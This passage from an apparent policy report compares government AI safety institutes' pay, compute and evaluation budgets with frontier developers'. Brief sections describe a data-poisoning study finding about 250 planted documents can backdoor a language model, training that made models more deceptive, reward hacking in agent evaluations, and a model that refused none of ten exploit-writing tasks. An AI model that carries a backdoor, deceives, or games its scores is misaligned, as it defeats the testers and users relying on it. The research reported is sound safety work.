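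Companies do not record such gains as pay in their accounts. Under British and American accounting rules, a company normally values a share award when it grants it and spreads that cost over the period in which the employee earns it. An employee with an option to buy shares at $2.91 had a gain of $80.09 on each share at the flotation, nearly all of it from the rise in Anthropic's value since the grant. The staff costs of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore show roughly what the companies intended to give employees, whose actual gains depend on the share price.

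A person who joins Anthropic now receives shares at the current price and gains more only if the price keeps rising. What someone made by joining Anthropic in 2023 is therefore a poor measure of what an AISI recruit gives up in 2026. The $1.28 million annual cost is a better guide to a new employee's package than the $43.9 million of accumulated awards.

A flotation nonetheless makes the same award more attractive. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and a cautious recruit may value them at much less than their official price. Dina (2026) reports in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. The sale to investors raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so there is now a large market for the rest once the company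 lets staff sell them. Government institutes are therefore competing with an offer that is now close to cash.

### One engineer in three cities

AISI in London would probably offer a research engineer with several years' experience a Level 5 post, with a salary of about £110,000. CAISI in Washington could offer the same engineer at most about $200,000 without an exception. The middle of the AI Office's advertised range in Brussels is $87,500.

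The table uses company averages for the developers. The London comparison uses OpenAI UK's figures. The Brussels comparison uses the same figures, converted at $1.34 to the pound, because Brussels has no comparable set of accounts. The Washington comparison uses figures for Anthropic, whose main offices are in San Francisco. Anthropic's cost per employee does not separate salary from shares, so the table assumes that salary makes up a third of it, as at OpenAI UK.

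Total compensation for public-sector staff is salary plus benefits. In London, the benefits counted are AISI's pension contributions. In Washington, benefits are assumed to be worth 30% of salary, and in Brussels, allowances and pension are assumed to be worth about 40%.

| Institute's city | Institute's salary | Developer's salary | Institute's total | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | £110,000 | £790,000 | £128,000 | £2.35 million |
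| Washington | Up to $200,000 | $430,000 | Up to $260,000 | $1.28 million |
| Brussels | $87,500 | $1.06 million | $120,000 | $3.15 million |

The developer pays a salary about seven times that of the government institute in London, at least twice that in Washington and twelve times that in Brussels. Its total compensation is 18 times as high as the institute's in London, at least five times as high in Washington and 26 times as high in Brussels. Comparing only salaries would miss most of the gap, because the developer's shares are worth about twice as much as the salary.

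These ratios are probably too high for an ordinary engineer. If a mid-career engineer earned half the company average, the developer's total package would be worth about nine times AISI's, two and a half times CAISI's and 13 times the AI Office's, but in Washington the salaries alone would be almost equal. The American salary comparison is therefore weak evidence of a gap, and it also depends on an assumed split between salary and shares. The evidence for a gap in total compensation is much stronger, because the gap remains in all three cities even after halving the developer's figure.

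The ratios do not rank the institutes. Washington looks best partly because the table uses the federal pay ceiling, which many CAISI engineers will not reach, and partly because Anthropic's average is lower than OpenAI UK's. Anthropic's 5,300 employees may include a larger share of lower-paid staff than OpenAI's 110 in London.

Tax narrows the pay gap in London a little. At current British rates, the AISI engineer keeps about £72,000 of a £110,000 salary and the OpenAI engineer keeps about £431,000 of £790,000. The OpenAI engineer therefore earns about six times as much after tax, compared with about seven times before tax.

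Tax makes more difference to the comparison between the two European institutes. AISI's £110,000 is worth about $148,000, well above the $120,000 at the top of the AI Office's range, but British tax reduces it to about $97,000. If EU tax took 20% of the Brussels salary, the AI Office engineer would keep $96,000, or about $115,000 with an expatriation allowance. An experienced engineer who moved to Brussels could therefore take home more than at AISI, while a Belgian who already lived there would take home about the same. At the middle of the AI Office's range, AISI would still pay more after tax.

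AISI could not match OpenAI UK's pay with its present budget. It had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, according to Transformer. Paying each of them OpenAI UK's average total pay would cost about £211 million a year, three and a half times AISI's core budget of £60 million. Matching the salaries without the shares would cost £71 million, still more than the core budget. Giving each of the 90 an extra £110,000 a year would cost about £10 million before pensions and payroll taxes, a sixth of the core budget. AISI could afford this if the government allowed it, but a Level 5 engineer would still earn far less than at OpenAI.

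### Pay at universities and charities

For the many people who could test models but do not work for a developer, the institutes pay fairly well. The Alan Turing Institute, a charity that serves as Britain's national institute for AI, advertised a research engineer job at £45,505 to £51,241 (*AI Security Research Engineer*, 2026). Moving from the middle of that range to the middle of AISI's Level 3 would raise pay by 45%, and moving to Level 4 would raise it by 86%.

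AISI's pay advantage is smaller for senior researchers. The Alan Turing Institute also advertised a permanent research post at £96,000 to £115,000, which overlaps with AISI's Level 5. A researcher at that stage might move to AISI for access to unreleased models, but would earn little more unless AISI offered Level 6 or 7.

The AI Office can also compete with academia. Its pay is decent by academic standards, according to Transformer, and its low tax also helps. The $55,000 minimum is about £41,000, slightly below the bottom of the Turing Institute's range for a security engineer. The $120,000 maximum is about £89,000, close to the middle of AISI's Level 4.

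Universities and charities have no shares to offer, so they pay little beyond salary and pension. An institute can beat that with a modest allowance, but it can't do the same for an engineer at a frontier developer, who may have several years' worth of unvested shares. Present pay scales therefore make it easier to recruit from academia, whose researchers may be very good at designing tests but have rarely seen a frontier model being trained. An institute needs some people with that experience, because developers don't tell it how they train their models and it has to work out what to look for.

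## What computing inventories and access agreements show

AISI has the clearest claim to public computing power. The British government has promised it dedicated time on Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 AI chips. It is unclear how much time. CAISI and the AI Office belong to governments with faster machines, but neither has a comparable public guarantee. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone used about 320 times Isambard-AI's compute.

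A gap of this size rules out training a frontier model on the British machine, but it matters much less for testing one. A closed model, whose weights the developer does not release, normally runs on the developer's computers no matter who tests it, so an institute's access agreement matters more than its chips.

### Isambard-AI and AISI's share

Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, launched in July 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Each of its Nvidia GH200 chips combines an ordinary processor with an H100, a graphics chip (GPU) that researchers use as a standard unit of AI compute. The machine cost £225 million, nearly four times AISI's annual core budget. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), in *Isambard-AI*, put the total at more than £300 million, including electricity and support staff over five to six years of service.

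AISI shares Isambard-AI with many other users. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that about 4,000 people used it for around 1,000 projects in its first year, and that every call for applications attracted more demand than the machine could meet. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if it runs nonstop (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Start-ups alone asked for more than 67 million in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Applicants may ask for more than they need, but the government responded by doubling the compute on offer to these companies. Isambard-AI had gained no chips since its launch, according to a minister's answer of April 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so more time for start-ups probably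 means less for other users.

AISI does not have to compete in the open calls. In DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government guaranteed separate tracks for AISI and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. Each decides how to use its computing time. This protects AISI's independence by letting it run a test without having to persuade a panel of scientists that the test is worthwhile. But the guarantee is hard to assess without a number of hours, and the trade association techUK asked for more detail on the allocations when the roadmap came out.

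The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of compute. That figure is the value of entire national programmes, not AISI's share. If AISI had a tenth of Isambard-AI, it would have about 545 chips and 4.8 million GPU-hours a year. The largest award in the open calls is 1.4 million GPU-hours, according to Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

There is firmer evidence that AISI has used the machine. For one study, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models on text containing planted documents to find out how many it takes to create a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes a model misbehave. About 250 were enough, almost regardless of the model's size. AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* called this the largest study of data poisoning to date.

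In another project, Geodesic Research worked with AISI to train models on invented news, research articles and fiction about AI. Models trained on text about deceptive AI became more deceptive, while text about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect even when it made up only 0.1% of the training data. Both teams had to control the training data, which they could not have done through a chatbot's interface. But because these were research projects on models the teams trained themselves, they do not show that AISI uses Isambard-AI for its main work of testing frontier models.

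### The planned twentyfold expansion

Isambard-AI is the larger part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the government's pool of AI computers. AIRR launched with one other machine, Dawn in Cambridge, which had 1,024 Intel chips. In June 2026 Cambridge launched Zenith, a £36 million upgrade with about six times Dawn's performance.

DSIT plans to expand the AIRR from 21 to 420 exaflops by 2030, for more than £1 billion. An exaflop is a quintillion (10^18) calculations per second. Much of the growth will come late. Hazell (2026) reports in *UK Sovereign AI* that a new £750 million machine will not go live until 2030, with £400 million of the money reserved for specialised chips, including some for inference.

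Twentyfold growth in five years is slow by industry standards. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows twentyfold in less than two years, so a public machine that takes five years to grow as much could still fall further behind.

AISI's research would still benefit. For example, the number of documents needed to poison a model does not depend on how many chips OpenAI has. AISI could run 20 times as many poisoning experiments, or much larger ones, if its share of the AIRR stayed constant.

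### American and European supercomputers

The American government owns the three fastest supercomputers in the June 2025 TOP500 ranking, which TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* reproduces. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, all at Energy Department laboratories, were about five to eight times as fast as Isambard-AI, which came 11th. The ranking measures speed at high-precision arithmetic, which suits physics simulations. AI models use much lower precision, so the ranking is only a loose guide to how well a machine would run them.

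These laboratories use their supercomputers for other work. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, and scientists compete for time on Frontier and Aurora. The National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, pools computing from public bodies and companies for researchers and teachers. It is meant to widen access to AI research, not to supply computing to a government body that tests AI.

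CAISI could probably borrow some of this capacity. In 2024 it set up a taskforce on national security testing, which includes the Energy Department and several of its laboratories. Such cooperation can give CAISI specialists and perhaps a machine for a particular project, but it is weaker than a standing allocation. CAISI could not easily rent a substitute, because at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, its entire $10 million budget would pay for about 570 GPUs for a year.

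The EU shares supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU, European countries and private members. Its machines include JUPITER in Germany, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. JUPITER uses the same type of chip as Isambard-AI and was nearly four times as fast in the June 2025 ranking. Researchers, companies and public bodies can apply for time on these machines, including those in Britain, which is a member.

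The AI Office has close ties to this network because the Commission helps to fund it. But being able to apply for time on a busy machine does not guarantee getting it, and an office investigating an urgent risk could not wait months for the next call for applications. It may not have to wait, because Article 92 of the AI Act gives it access to models through the developer's own interface.

### Developers' computing power

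Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five developers in H100-equivalents, using financial filings, studies of large data centres and the developers' disclosures about electricity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. Isambard-AI has about 5,448 H100-equivalents, one for each of its chips.

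| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Multiple of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 320 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 290 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 220 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 180 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 110 |

The ranges are wide, and OpenAI's multiple could be anywhere from 230 to 400. The totals also include chips used to serve customers. Serving customers took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so its multiple for research and training alone would be about 160. On the other hand, AISI can use only some of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips, which are for the whole country.

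The gap has probably grown since December 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and estimates that this spending is quadrupling each year. The spending for that quarter is more than 30 times what Isambard-AI cost.

Counting H100-equivalents may also understate the developers' advantage in running agents, which depends on a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its raw speed. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Isambard-AI has none of the newer chips, which are better suited to agents.

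The largest single AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI puts at 7% of Colossus 2's total. That gives Colossus 2 about 1.2 million, more than 200 times as many as Isambard-AI.

### A frontier training run on Isambard-AI

A simple formula gives the time that a training run would take:

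time = operations needed / (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and 40% is a reasonable figure for utilisation in a large training run.

Isambard-AI's advertised speed of 21 exaflops works out to almost 3.9 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, about four times the peak of 9.89 × 10^14 that Epoch AI uses in its cost calculations. The advertised figure is for 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster but less precisely, and it appears to count a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. The lower figure is the right one for 16-bit numbers, which training runs have mostly used.

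No developer publishes the number of operations used to train its latest models, so this input is the least certain. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives 1.3 × 10^27 for a frontier model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. This is one analyst's estimate, but plausible, since it is only 2.6 times the Grok 4 figure.

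For Grok 4, the calculation is 5 × 10^26 / (5,448 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4), which gives 232 million seconds, or 7.4 years. The table shows the same calculation for the larger run and for two other sets of chips.

| Computer | 5 × 10^26 operations | 1.3 × 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 7.4 years | 19 years |
| AIRR as planned for 2030 | 4 months | 11 months |
| Colossus 2 | 13 days | 33 days |

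Isambard-AI would reach the end of its expected service life before finishing either run. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic could halve the times, but the 19-year run would still take more than nine years. Even if the AIRR reaches its full planned size in 2030, it would need most of a year to repeat a 2026 run, with no other users. The forum post's forecast for a frontier model in 2028 is 2 × 10^28 operations, about 15 times as many as for the 2026 run.

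Epoch AI uses the same formula to calculate cost, dividing the operations by the number that one chip completes in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. The smaller run needs about 350 million GPU-hours and the larger one about 910 million. At $2 per hour, they would cost $700 million and $1.8 billion. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so a developer might pay considerably less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates the most expensive run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, counting only hardware and energy. None of these figures covers the experiments before the final run. Such experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

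AISI's £60 million would rent about a ninth of the chips for the smaller run, though a tester has no need to repeat one.

### What each kind of test needs

Different tests need very different amounts of hardware. The table gives rough numbers for a large model.

| Task | Access needed | Chips the institute needs |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning a closed model or running it as an agent | Developer's interface | None for the model itself |
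| Running an open-weight model | Downloaded weights | About 4 to 12 per copy |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a service from the developer | A few to a few hundred |
| Interpretability | Weights and internal signals | At least as many as running the model |
| Training a small research model | Data and code | Tens to hundreds |
| Training a frontier model | Data and code | Hundreds of thousands |

Most of AISI's best-known work is the kind described in the top row. Its red team sends prompts to a company's servers, which do the computing and return the answers. AISI has to provide only the test environment, such as a simulated company network that an agent tries to break into, and ordinary servers can run it. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model before release. AISI published results six days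 after the announcement. If the limit was how many prompts Anthropic's servers would accept, a supercomputer 10 times the size of Isambard-AI would not have produced those results any sooner.

An institute can run an open-weight model without asking permission, because the developer lets anyone download the weights. At 8-bit precision each weight takes one byte, so a model with a trillion weights occupies about 1,000 gigabytes. Isambard-AI groups its chips in fours, and each group has around 864 gigabytes of memory, so two or three of its 1,362 groups could hold such a model. CAISI studies Chinese models, which are often open-weight, and could hold one this size on a few rented servers.

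Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Testers use it to find out whether someone could remove a model's safeguards, or whether the model has abilities it does not normally show. Adjusting every weight can take around 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a trillion-weight model might occupy 20 or more of Isambard-AI's groups. Other methods need less memory because they train only a small set of added weights. For a closed model, the institute has to use a fine-tuning service on the developer's servers, and the developer can decide which examples to accept.

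Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it, for example by looking for signals that appear when the model recognises a test. This does not take many more chips than running the model, but it requires access to internal signals that a normal interface does not show. The obstacle to studying a closed model this way is therefore getting the developer's permission. AISI says its collaborations with companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches", but this apparently does not cover how they train their leading models.

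AISI has more than enough computing power to train a small model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens needs about 2 × 10^22 operations, which a tenth of Isambard-AI could complete in little more than a day. An institute can learn a great deal from such models about how dangerous behaviour arises, but it cannot assume that a far more capable frontier model will behave the same way.

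### Credits from developers

British officials have also accepted computing from the companies. The largest published example is the AI Biosecurity Lab, a non-profit separate from AISI. The lab is meant to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccine development. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

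Stan (2026) emphasises in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that neither company is contributing cash. OpenAI will give £100 million in compute and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Two-thirds of the lab's announced £300 million therefore cannot be spent on biologists' salaries or laboratory equipment.

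The gift probably also costs the companies less than £200 million. If a company spends 50p to supply model use that it sells for £1, credits with a face value of £100 million cost it £50 million, and any credits the lab doesn't use cost it nothing. Credits can still be very useful to a lab that would otherwise have paid to use the same models. But they tie the lab to its donors, because software and working habits built around one company's models are expensive to change.

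The announced British lab will depend on models from two American companies, which is in tension with the government's stated aims. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) quotes Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, as saying of the same package that "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

AISI has a financial link to developers too. It runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. The grants website Granted AI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the backers of the project's £27 million budget, alongside public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. AISI tests models from two of the backers, though the project's money does not pay for AISI's tests.

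### Whether credits weaken independence

Free model credits could weaken a tester's independence even without a corrupt deal. An institute that plans its work around the credits may soften a report, delay it or choose a less awkward subject for fear of annoying the donor and losing them. Outsiders would find this hard to detect.

The Biosecurity Lab is a poor example of this danger because its job is to use the donors' models, not to judge them. Any effect on AISI would be indirect. The government that accepted the gift also runs AISI, so a harsh AISI report on OpenAI could trouble officials who value OpenAI's £100 million, though no such pressure has been documented. The data-poisoning study is slight evidence against the worry, since AISI worked with Anthropic and published an unwelcome result. But the result concerned language models in general rather than an Anthropic product.

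Defenders of credits can reply that any tester of a closed model has to use the developer's systems anyway. Even if AISI paid full price for every prompt, the developer could record its questions, limit their number, supply a slightly different model or end the connection. Even paying customers lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, when a US export order led the company to switch them off worldwide. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister attributed AISI's early access to developers' respect for it. That respect may be harder to keep after a damaging report, regardless of who pays for the computing.

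This reply is right that a tester cannot avoid using the developer's computers, but that doesn't mean the developer should pay for their use. A tester with its own money can decide how far to search. Suppose a model gives one alarming answer in 1,000 attempts, and the institute wants another 100,000 attempts to find out why. If it has a fixed stock of credits, it may have to ask the company for more just when the company would prefer it to stop. An institute with its own budget can continue, within the limits the company sets for other customers.

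An institute with its own money can also check a model after release without identifying itself, by opening an ordinary account and comparing the answers with those from its official one. If they differ, the developer may have treated the tester specially. This doesn't work before release, when the developer controls every account, so it cannot replace early access.

The case against accepting credits is strongest when an institute uses them for its core tests and could not afford to replace them. AISI, with £60 million a year, can more easily refuse them than CAISI can. Credits are a smaller concern when they support a side project or come from several competing companies at once.

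Institutes can use public supercomputers to get around the problem only if developers give them the model weights. A few of Isambard-AI's 1,362 groups of chips could probably run a closed model, so capacity would not be the main difficulty. But developers have a strong reason to refuse, because Isambard-AI has thousands of users and a thief who copied the weights would have the whole model. AISI and CAISI would have to persuade developers to share them. The draft European rules would let the AI Office ask for the weights, but it would then need a secure machine to run the model.

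## What evaluations cost and what the institutes have achieved

Testing a frontier model costs far less than training one. At early 2026 prices, AISI could run its main cyber tests on a new model for about $6,500 in inference, and on a dozen models for $78,000, about a thousandth of its core annual budget. Staff time, building tests and recruiting participants each cost more than that. Small public teams working at this scale have produced useful results, some of which contradicted developers' own claims. But testing is becoming more expensive as models take on longer tasks.

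### Inference for a cyber evaluation

The inference cost of a test is a simple product:

total = cost per attempt × attempts per task × tasks × models

An attempt, or run, is one try at a task by an AI agent. Evaluators cap the number of tokens a run can use, because a stuck agent could otherwise carry on indefinitely. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run cost around $10 under a cap of 50 million tokens, and every run cost less than $60. AISI has 96 narrow cyber tasks, each testing a particular skill, and normally gives a model five attempts at each task.

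AISI also has two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. It usually allows 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. A 100-million-token attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Test | Cost per attempt | Attempts | Tasks | One model | 12 models |
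|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow cyber tasks | $10 | 5 | 96 | $4,800 | $57,600 |
| Cyber ranges | $85 | 10 | 2 | $1,700 | $20,400 |
| Total | | | | $6,500 | $78,000 |

The $10 average comes from a subset of the tasks and from models released up to November 2025, so newer models could cost more to test. If they cost five times as much per run, testing a dozen would cost $390,000. That is 0.5% of AISI's core budget, but almost 4% of CAISI's.

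The cost per run varies widely with the difficulty of the work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports that 21,730 runs on tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. In *AutoformBench* (2026), nine models had to translate advanced mathematics into a language that a computer can check. The 3,069 runs cost $125,606, or about $41 each.

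Failed runs accounted for 62% of the cost of *AutoformBench*, and the 59 tasks that no model solved accounted for almost a quarter. Evaluators can't simply drop those tasks, because they show where a model's abilities end. To reduce the cost, *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes predicting from an agent's early steps whether it will succeed, and stopping the run once the outcome is clear. The proposal is for software tests, where a single pass through one set of tasks can cost more than $2,200.

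### Staff, test-building and human participants

Much of the work in an evaluation is checking that the results are real. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first learn how a new model behaves on a small set of tasks and choose the tools to give it. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. The runs should take a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and tasks need fixing. Several people also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

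If four specialists, each paid $250,000 a year, spent two weeks on a model, their time would cost about $38,000. That is six times the inference bill for AISI's cyber tests. METR does not say how many people it uses, but even one specialist's time for two weeks would cost more than the inference.

Building a test takes longer than running it. AISI used an outside security firm to design and build the cyber ranges for its research, but SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* does not give a price. If three specialists worked on a range for six months, at £200,000 a year each, it would cost £300,000, or about $400,000. The institute can then use the range to test many models, until it becomes too easy for them.

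CAISI has reduced this cost by adapting other people's tasks. One of its cyber tests uses 285 challenges from a platform at Arizona State University, and another comes from Carnegie Mellon University. The answers to public tasks may end up in a model's training data, so CAISI also wrote PortBench, a private test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

Human baselines, which show how long people take on the tasks given to AI models, cost more as the tasks get longer. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $480,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to leave their jobs for several weeks.

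Some evaluations need large numbers of ordinary people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports on 19 models that tried to change the views of 76,977 participants on 707 political issues, and checks the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Instructions and extra training that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. They mattered more to persuasion than the model's size or how well it tailored arguments to the individual, so an institute that monitored only the largest models would miss much of the risk.

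The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues lists AISI as an affiliation for five of its ten authors, and the rest came from universities. Assuming each participant was paid $3, payments alone would have come to about $230,000, three times the inference bill for cyber tests on a dozen models. AISI could easily afford this, but a few such studies a year would take a noticeable share of CAISI's $10 million.

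### AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview

AISI's best-known evaluation in 2026 was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model first attempted capture-the-flag tasks, which required it to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. It had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the harder ones. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

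AISI then ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete the other simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves attacking the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

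AISI's ranges have no staff defending them, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. So AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. With 3 successes in 10, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that, a month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be chance, but completing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress.

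Outside evidence broadly supports AISI's assessment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding new flaws was less clear.

### Measuring how far Chinese models lag

AISI and CAISI have both measured how far the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, lag behind closed American ones. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the gap suggests roughly how long defenders have before today's most dangerous cyber abilities become available without restrictions.

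AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 of its narrow cyber tasks. AISI allowed five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer ranges it was closer to Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

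CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests and also matched the model's cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on rented cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions or supply a special version. The two institutes' agreement makes it less likely that either result came from a quirk in one institute's tasks.

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, on nine benchmarks covering cyber-attacks, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI chose its set of tests in advance, to avoid picking the ones that made the model look good or bad. It then combined the scores using a method inspired by item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who answer different questions. The formula is:

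p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ converts the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI estimates θ and δ together from all the results, then converts ability into a score. Each 400-point increase in the score multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

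DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months older. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched models only two months older. The two assessments differed mainly because the first included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private. On PortBench, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

CAISI's token caps may have affected these results. CAISI allowed 1 million tokens on its cyber and PortBench tasks, while AISI has allowed up to 50 million, though the two figures are not directly comparable because CAISI weights different kinds of token differently. If American models make better use of extra tokens, the real gap is wider than eight months. AISI's testing of GLM-5.2 suggests the effect may be small, because the comparison came out the same when AISI raised the cap to 50 million.

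Some evidence suggests that CAISI, an American government body, does not favour American products in its evaluations. In 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. Seven months later, it published a result that helped the Chinese company, finding DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

The institutes can also work quickly together. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights public by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. In 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The institutes called the results preliminary because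 Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

### The case that a small team is enough

The main argument for small institutes is that they do not have to repeat what developers spend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training of released models. AISI's entire core budget is less than 2% of that $5 billion. Its cyber tests on one model used $6,500 of inference, about 1/77,000 of the $500 million spent on final training.

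Public teams have also found things that developers had missed or left out, in several documented cases. In the clearest case involving a leading American product, AISI's red team broke a set of ChatGPT safeguards in six hours, even though OpenAI has its own safety testers.

Most of the published examples from CAISI concern Chinese developers' claims. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai had published no results on safeguards. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, the model refused none of them. A buyer or government that relied on Z.ai's figures would have overestimated the model's coding ability and not known about its weak safeguards.

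AISI also found that models could solve about 8% of its cyber tasks only when it raised the token cap from 10 million to 50 million, well above what most evaluators allowed. Anyone who used a lower cap, including a developer, could therefore have underestimated how dangerous a model was.

These cases show that a team of about a hundred people can do original work, but not how much it misses, because nobody can count the faults that both the developer and the institute overlooked. Exaggerated benchmark scores are also easier to expose than rare failures in a model that otherwise behaves well.

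### Longer tasks and faster releases

The argument from cheap inference assumes that tests will stay about as long as they are now. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take on the same task, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the length of a task requires between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. An agent uses millions of tokens on work that takes a person an hour and billions on work that takes a week.

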